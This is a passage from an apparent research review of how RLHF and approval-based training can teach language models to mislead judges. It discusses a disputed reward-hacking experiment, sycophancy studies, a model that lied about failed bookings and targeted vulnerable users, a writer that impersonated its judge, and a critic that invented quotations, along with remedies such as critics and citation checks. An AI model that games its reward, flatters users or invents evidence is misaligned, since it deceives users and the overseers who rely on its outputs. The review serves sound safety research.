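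Chandna and colleagues complain, almost correctly, that the paper never mentions these restrictions. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues list the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, without the passage. But the list also omits the passage from the writer's inputs, even though the writer received part of it, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

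The problem was milder for programs. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected roughly 35% of them according to the critique's summary and 30% according to its detailed section. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They also suggest that missing details may have encouraged complicated code to cover cases the description left out. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

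### The rerun and its limits

Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setting with three changes. They gave both the writer and the reward model the full passage. They replaced Llama 2, which couldn't process passages that long, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts to make the writer reason before answering and to tell the reward model to judge correctness and distrust unverified quotations. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but restored the original restrictions on the passage.

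| Run | Writer | Passage | Prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Llama 2 7B | Cut for the writer, missing for the reward model | Original | Fell slightly |
| Partial fix | Llama 3.1 8B | Cut for the writer, missing for the reward model | New | Stayed close to chance |
| Full fix | Llama 3.1 8B | Complete for both | New | Rose from 49% to 72% |

The difference between the last two rows is the strongest result in the critique, because only access to the passage changed. When the writer could find the answer and the reward model could check it, training made the writer much more accurate.

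The starting figure is uncertain. In the appendix, accuracy rises from 36% to 70%. For a question with two options, 36% is well below chance, most likely because some answers were unfinished. Chandna and colleagues report that early in training, while the model was learning the new format, it sometimes ran out of space before giving its answer. If that explains the low figure, part of a rise from 36% would come from the model learning to finish its answers. The final figures of 70% and 72% are close to each other and well above chance.

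However, the runs don't fully support the critique's claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. Reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in the partial fix, where the text was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have removed it. The researchers didn't test these two changes separately, partly because each run with full passages needed eight A100 processors for about three days.

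Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the usual one because it requires accuracy to fall. Their notes on the charts imply that the reward rose in every run. If it did, the partial fix still produced reward hacking in the usual sense, because accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rises without a gain in correctness, not that correctness falls.

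The new prompts made the rerun differ from ordinary practice in the other direction. They describe an automatic check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, a tool that annotators comparing two chatbot answers don't usually have. They also instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. This makes it harder to gain from invented evidence, the tactic that misled people in the original experiment.

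The most important gap is that nobody judged the new outputs. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy, but the original experiment's central finding was that people accepted more of the wrong answers. A model that gets 72% of questions right still gets 28% wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more convincing, less convincing, or neither. Chandna and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. That makes an increase in misleading answers less likely, but it doesn't replace measuring whether one occurred.

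The replication also covered only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model had the same missing passages, so the objection probably applies to it too. The programming setting has different flaws, and no one has reported results with them fixed.

### The reply

The December 2025 forum version of the critique includes a reply by Wen and colleagues. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate because they wanted to study what happens under flawed supervision. They call the experiment a model organism, meaning a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

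On intent, they argue that they never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving people. Developers often use rewards that a model can exploit, which alone doesn't make the resulting misbehaviour intentional. They add that their reward models differed enough from real people for the deception to count as unintended, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

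This use of the word is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether the experiment was realistic. A developer can cause a problem unintentionally through a mistake that few others would make. The original paper called the pipeline standard and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed to be exploited. Readers would naturally have assumed that a model answering questions about a passage could read the passage.

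Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Training on long texts does take more computing power, as the rerun showed. But the harm from truncation depends on what it removes. A chatbot may still answer well without the beginning of a long conversation, whereas in this experiment truncation usually removed the information needed to answer the question. A developer with little computing power could have chosen shorter passages.

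Wen and colleagues have a stronger defence of the reward models. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long document, so they withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate weak supervision. They point to earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two sides. The people in this experiment also had the passage for three minutes, so the reward models had less information than the people whose approval they represented.

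### What survives the dispute

The finding that these outputs misled people still holds. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, could consult the passage or run tests, and earned more for correct verdicts, yet they accepted far more wrong outputs from the model after its training. A bug in the training code can explain why the model wrote such outputs, but it doesn't change the verdicts people gave. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to mislead people from a reward that doesn't depend on correctness, even if no one rewards deception itself.

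The dispute puts in doubt whether ordinary RLHF produces this effect, and how large it would be. The original question-answering experiment doesn't show whether a model would become more persuasive instead of more accurate when it could do either, because the model mostly had no way to become more accurate. The rerun suggests that a model will often improve its accuracy if it can. The programming result is more reliable, since most problem descriptions were complete. But its reward came from a pair of easy tests rather than a model of human preferences, so it isn't a typical example of RLHF either.

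An experiment would settle the dispute if it gave the writer and the reward model the full passage, trained with all three rewards, and then had people judge the outputs under the original conditions. The original human study took 150 hours, so the judging would be feasible by the field's standards.

Of the two faults in the question-answering setup, the reward model's lack of access to the passage is the more realistic for long-form writing. A judge who scores a 5,000-word report without opening its sources has much the same information as that reward model. This is common, and sometimes unavoidable when sources are behind a paywall. A writer that can't read its own sources is less typical, although a research system that reads only abstracts or search results comes close. A developer who wants to use RLHF for reports should therefore check what both the writer and the judge can read.

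Applying these results to long reports is an extrapolation, because the evaluators judged short arguments and programs. A long report could mislead more easily, since a judge with 45 minutes and 60 cited claims has 45 seconds per claim, compared with three minutes for a single answer in the experiment. But a false account is also harder to keep consistent in a long report, which contains more facts that could contradict one another. The experiment doesn't show which effect matters more. It also scored each answer as either correct or incorrect, and there is no close equivalent for a report that is partly right and partly wrong.

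### A validation that training makes obsolete

The size of the effect is uncertain, but a hypothetical example shows how it could affect checks on a judge. Before training, the judge approves 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and 60% of the writer's outputs are correct. Training raises the judge's false positive rate from 40% to 65%, about as much as in the task-specific setting, and changes nothing else. The table gives the results for 100 outputs.

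| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Correct and approved | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong and approved | 16 | 26 |
| Total approved | 70 | 80 |
| Estimate of correct outputs, using the old error rates | 60 | 80 |
| Estimate of correct outputs, using the new error rates | 60 | 60 |

Approval rises from 70% to 80% with no gain in correctness, so anyone who relies on the judge's approval will accept wrong outputs more often. The share of approved outputs that are wrong rises from 23% (16 of 70) before training to about 33% (26 of 80) afterwards.

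If a developer corrects for the judge's errors using the rates measured before training, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 80%. Outdated rates again double a false gain, here from 10 points to 20, because the correction attributes all the extra approvals to better work.

A writer trained on the judge's approval therefore needs a new human check, just as a different system would. Both error rates need measuring again, because people in the task-specific setting apparently approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. The new estimate will also be less precise, because the gap between the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong outputs has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.25. With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 checked ones, the 95% interval widens from roughly 44–76% to roughly 29–91%, and restoring the old precision would take nearly four times as much checking.

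The people doing the new check also need more time or better information than the judge had, or the trained writer's outputs may mislead them in the same way. If they recognise all 60 correct outputs but also accept half of the 26 wrong ones that the judge approved, they will count 73 of every 100 outputs as correct. The developer would then record a 13-point improvement, supported by a new human check.

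## What other studies find when models are trained for approval or persuasion

The dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues leaves open how often training for approval makes a model more misleading. Other studies provide relevant evidence, but their models were trained to optimise different things: the preferences of paid annotators, users' ratings, or how far people changed their opinions.

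### Annotators who like agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When users doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

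In one test that applies directly to model judges, they asked the assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to have written or liked the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. A model judge's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote a text and what the user thinks of it.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of responses from preference data that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a regression to predict which response people chose. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. But people also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than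 about six percentage points. The measure of truthfulness is weak because GPT-4 may have labelled some confident errors as truthful.

In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 known misconceptions, and one response corrected it while another agreed convincingly. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

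Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Sampling this way with Claude 2's reward model made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on texts. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

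Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 saved versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That training can include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preferences alone are responsible.

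### How a preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a four-step mathematical argument showing when a bias in people's choices makes a model more sycophantic.

1. A user's request contains a false belief. Raters compare responses that agree with it and responses that correct it. If a share p of raters prefers the agreeing response in a pair, the bias for that pair is ln(p / (1 − p)). The bias for the request is the average over all such pairs.
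2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes them exactly, the average reward for agreeing responses exceeds the average for correcting ones by precisely this bias.
3. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β is how strongly training pursues reward.
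4. If a is the share of agreeing responses before training, that share changes by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over correcting ones, and Z is the average over all responses.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, and in every pair of responses 73% of raters prefer the one that agrees. The reward for agreeing is then 1 higher than the reward for disagreeing. Training raises the rate of agreement from 40% to 64% with β = 1, and to 83% with β = 2. With β = 1, a model that started at 1% would end below 3%. The increase in percentage points is therefore largest when the model already gave both answers often.

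The average bias predicts the direction of the change in agreement only when training is light. Suppose that for nine out of ten agreeing responses, 60% of raters prefer the response to the correction, but only 1% prefer the tenth, which is dreadful. The average bias is −0.09, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β = 1, training almost eliminates the dreadful response and raises agreement from 40% to 47%.

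Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-reward response from N candidates, made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. This result is partly expected, since reward scores both sorted the questions and selected the responses. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the whole set than it had been before that training.

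The test measured bias in reward models, not in the people whose choices trained them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that human bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also judges the responses, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that match it. Chatbot Arena collects votes this way. Their suspicion is untested, but a developer can avoid the problem by having each report judged by someone other than the person who commissioned it.

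They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with 73% of raters, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 40%. They haven't tested the correction in training, and it requires recognising agreement reliably and knowing which beliefs are false, which for a long report is most of the work.

### Claims the evaluator cannot check

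*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to study how RLHF affects a model's regard for truth. A user asks an AI assistant whether a product has a certain feature. The user can see only the price, while the assistant has some or all of the product's details, so the researchers could check each claim against the information the assistant had. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

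| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the share of claims that a product had the feature that were supported by the assistant's information fell from 73% before training to 39% after. Meanwhile, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose greatly, to more than 80%.

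The model still seems to encode the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims depended much less on those beliefs after training. These probabilities measure belief only indirectly, but the comparison with the product information doesn't use them.

Liang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini to count misleading language, including paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The writer of the bus report would be paltering if they praised the buses' reliability in the trial but left out that the trial ended in September. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF increased paltering by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% in 2,400 scenarios with other assistants and 4.1% on political questions. The trained models and the shop came from the same earlier study, so the smaller increases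 may be a better guide to other uses.

These counts are less reliable than the claims about products. When people labelled the same kinds of language, their agreement with one another was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18). The model judge's agreement with the majority of people varied widely, with kappa between 0.21 and 0.80. It matched the majority perfectly in the clear cases, where at least 80% of people agreed.

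### Training on users' ratings

Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing, but users may rate a response highly before they discover what is wrong with it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, politics and travel bookings.

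In the travel conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but discouraged more users from making them. For most of the other behaviour, the study relied on a model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge truth or harm.

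In the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. Average quality can hide such a problem, and a random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable users.

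The study shows what a model can learn if users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues concede that the conversations about risky decisions were unrealistic. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. A model writing a report may have more information about its reader, for example if a councillor's request shows which answer they hope for.

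In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, an explanation that Shapira and colleagues consider consistent with theirs. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. Because the update changed several things at once, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

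### Rewarding persuasion itself

A developer can also reward a model for changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Language models tried to persuade participants on political issues in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

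The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The writing model then produced at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model chose one.

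| Method | Models | Extra change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Two versions of Llama 3.1 | +0.26 (p = 0.23) |
| Reward model | Two versions of Llama 3.1 | +2.32 (p < 0.001) |
| Reward model | Commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 (p = 0.86) |
| Reward model | Commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 (p < 0.001) |

The reward model raised the effect of the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to 9, but imitation made no clear difference. Commercial models gained little from the reward model, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. The reward model only selected replies and didn't change the model that wrote them, so reinforcement learning on the same reward could have a larger effect.

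The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Prompting and training that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to provide information, which changed opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The number of claims doesn't explain most of the reward model's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' replies, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing different prompts. The reward model probably also favoured replies that were persuasive for other reasons.

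A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested models that researchers had prompted, but not trained, to persuade. It compared them with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters, and the models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people gave more than three times as much extra money to a charity after talking to a model as after talking to a professional fundraiser.

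Much of the models' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. Their messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up". An automatic system checked the claims, and its mistakes would weaken the correlation, so people may have been somewhat better at noticing errors than this suggests.

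Models could be persuasive without being inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. The models' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

### Changing an opinion and accepting an error

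Neither persuasion study measured a false positive rate. An accurate report on electric buses might raise a councillor's support for them from 40 to 55 out of 100 without the councillor accepting any error. Another report might give the wrong winter range and leave support at 40, but still convince the councillor that its figures are correct. A reward for persuasion would favour the accurate report in this case, while a judge who approved both reports would be wrong about the second.

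People in the persuasion studies also had a different task from judges. They gave their opinions on policy, whereas Wen and colleagues paid people to find false claims. Readers who expect errors and have time to check for them should find more. The persuasion results matter for judging mainly because false claims seemed about as convincing as true ones to people who weren't checking.

### From short answers to reports

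None of these studies had people judge a full report. Sharma, Shapira, Liang and their colleagues worked with individual responses to users, and Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, a model wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, but people could object or ask questions along the way.

The 2025 persuasion study also tested a 200-word message that people simply read. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written message, which implies that the message alone changed opinions by about 7 points. A 5,000-word report has room for many more claims, but people may skim it, so we can't estimate its effect by scaling this figure up by length.

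The result from the simulated shop probably applies most directly to reports, because a judge who doesn't open the sources has to trust the writer's claims, just as a shopper who sees only the price has to trust what they are told about the product.

Training on preferences can also improve accuracy, as it did when Wen and colleagues' experiment was rerun with full passages. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user's mistake on most questions, and using them to select responses made agreement with the mistake less common on those questions. If reports follow the same pattern, training on a judge's approval should reduce errors that the judge can detect, such as contradictions between sections, but may increase errors that can be found only by checking a source.

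## Making wrong text easier to catch

If training on approval encourages errors that a judge can't see, the natural remedy is to make those errors easier to see. No method catches every error. The easiest is to change the score sheet, and one of the hardest is to wait and ask people who acted on the text how it turned out.

### Score correctness separately

Correctness needs its own score, preferably with its own pass mark, and that score has to measure the right thing. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks whether each citation's link in a research report works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. The table shows the share of citations that passed for four of the 14 models they tested.

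| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Averaging the three columns would give GPT-5.4 a respectable 80%, even though the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the tool fails a claim whether the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. The tool also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than the writer intended. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another framework, which measured citation accuracy between 78% and 94% for other systems.

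Citation scores depend heavily on how the scorer treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 real citations in AI answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, while 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong paper. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. On that scale, a report with half its claims fully supported and half unsupported averages 0, and so does a report with every claim partly supported. The paper therefore also gives the share of fully supported claims, which would be 50% for the first report and zero for the second.

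Citation scores miss claims without a citation and topics that the report leaves out, such as the grid connection in the bus report.

### Give the judge the sources and enough time

Access to the source can make a judge much more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked a model judge to choose between two answers to questions about a long story. The judge was right 48% of the time without the story and 92.5% with it.

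Even a judge that has the sources misses errors. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in a set of source passages, for example turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%. Three models answered questions from the altered passages and judged all the answers against the original passages. The judges flagged an error 85% of the time when an answer repeated the false fact, but only 67% of the time when it gave both the true and the false version. They were about as good at catching these errors in their own answers as in those of the other models.

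The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the false fact. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 contained a different, real error. One answer credited lease-accounting rules to the US securities regulator, while the source credited the body that sets accounting standards. Of the other three, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

The sample was targeted and had only one reviewer, and a less strict reviewer might have attributed some of the 22 to the altered passages. Even so, a developer who counts every unexpected flag as a false alarm may underrate a careful judge.

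Checking claims takes time, so it helps to check those that could change the verdict. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, tells its model judge that a web address doesn't prove a claim. It lets the judge request one narrow fact check per criterion, and only if the result could change the score. This saves work, but the judge has to pick the right claim to check, and it might never pick one that sounds plausible, such as a 30% loss of range in winter.

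Sources and time also don't help when the source is wrong. Even the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study, who could consult the literature, misjudged many claims.

### Check a sample of claims

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, five of them false, and a judge checks 20 at random. The judge misses all five if every one of them is among the 80 unchecked claims, which has a probability of

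(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) = 0.32

The judge therefore finds at least one false claim 68% of the time. The table gives the results for other sample sizes and the time needed to check each sample, assuming 17 minutes per claim, the earlier estimate for an expert's first check.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding a false claim | Average number found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
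| 10 | 42% | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 68% | 1 | 5.7 |
| 45 | 95% | 2.25 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 100% | 5 | 28.3 |

Checking a random 20 of a report's 100 claims takes a fifth of the work of checking them all, but if five claims are false, it misses four of them on average. A sample can help a reader decide whether to trust a report, but correcting the report requires checking every claim. A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if 12 of the 100 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

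These figures assume that the judge recognises every false claim in the sample. If the judge recognises only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 falls from 68% to 48%. Even after checking all 100 claims, the judge would find only three of the five false claims on average.

The sample doesn't have to be entirely random. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which looks for citation mistakes in AI research systems, samples sentences because there are too many to check, and discards those that don't need a citation. Huang and colleagues concentrated on important and risky claims. In the bus report, those would include the winter range and any figure that the recommendation depends on. Checking such claims should catch more of the serious errors, but it can't show what share of all claims is false. A judge who wants both could check the ten riskiest claims and ten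 random ones.

A model can also check every claim. Huang and colleagues built a checker that was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

Experts did better when they reviewed a model's verdicts and evidence than when they worked alone. After three rounds of review, with a better checker each time, their accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. In the first round, experts corrected their mistakes on 22.4% of the test claims after seeing a correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims again.

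The experts reviewed a claim only when the model disagreed with the current verdict, so a mistake both had made could go unnoticed. In the first round, both were wrong on 11.2% of the test claims.

### Add a critic

A critic is a model that argues that a text is wrong. The idea comes from research on debate, in which two models argue and a less capable judge decides which is right. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models read a story and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story but saw their arguments, with the genuine quotations marked. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser that defended the wrong answer half the time.

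| Help for the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when they saw a debate but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. This is the best argument for using a critic, because reading a report on its own is like hearing from a single adviser.

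The experiment's conditions favoured debate, since one side always had the right answer and the judge could rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the side defending the wrong answer could invent a story that fits it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own view, models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. A critic's argument is therefore useful mainly when it points to evidence the judge can check.

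Another approach is to train the model to write text that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that a model trained only to get school maths problems right wrote solutions that people struggled to judge in 45 seconds. They then trained a small model to recognise correct solutions and rewarded the writing model for convincing it, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong ones in a "sneaky" role.

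Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. But the writer solved fewer problems correctly than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also needs known correct answers for training, which research reports don't have.

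### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both writer and critic. They used true answers only to measure the results, not to train the writer. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed. The writer was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first but soon overtook it.

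The writer solved a competition-style maths problem, the critic responded, and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. If the judge sided with the writer six times, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution.

The baseline showed clear reward hacking, with the reward still rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The writer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks didn't appear, and accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer.

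| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between using the judge alone and using true answers. The gain is modest, but keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

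The 99.87% probability that the critic gives the higher peak is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Training with a critic also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the writer's solutions. Slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

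In early trials without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If the critic always wins, the writer gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Khan and colleagues had also limited each debater's argument to 150 words, partly to reduce the same bias.

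A word limit stops the critic from winning by length, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error and doesn't make the critic honest. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely confirmed them. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the writer reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, though the replies also used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues note that a separate study of debate training found higher accuracy but also a critic that exploited the judge.

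Simpler changes didn't work. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, because it chose between them for reasons other than correctness. Making the writer use short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

### From mathematics to reports

Each maths problem had one correct final answer, and the judge could often work it out. A report can be right about costs, be wrong about winter range and omit the grid connection. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when there is no single correct answer. A 150-word critique can also cover little of a report with 60 cited claims, so the critic would have to choose a few faults and leave out the rest.

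Reports might be easier to judge than maths solutions in one respect. When the judge saw a flaw in a maths solution, it still had to work out whether the final answer was wrong, which could mean solving the problem. A critic of the bus report could quote the sentence that gives the winter loss of range as 35%, and the judge could check that figure against the source in seconds. A critic could also point out a missing topic, which citation checking would not do.

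To test this, someone would have to train a writer on reports with a critic, then have experts check whether errors in the approved reports had become rarer. Until then, it is safer to use a critic to find claims worth checking than to let it decide the score.

### Collect feedback after the consequences

People who acted on a text may discover faults that no judge noticed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train two shopping assistants in a simulated shop. A simulated customer gave one model feedback right after the conversation, and gave the other feedback only after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then tested both models with 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

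| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Ordinary feedback failed because people were about equally happy with both assistants until they learned the outcome (first row).

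A shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution, but a council may wait years to learn how its buses perform in winter. *RLHS* avoids the delay by using a model to simulate the outcome. The simulation doesn't depend on what the writer said, so the writer can't improve its score by distorting it. But the simulation can reveal the error in the bus report only if it uses the correct figure for winter range, which the judge lacked.

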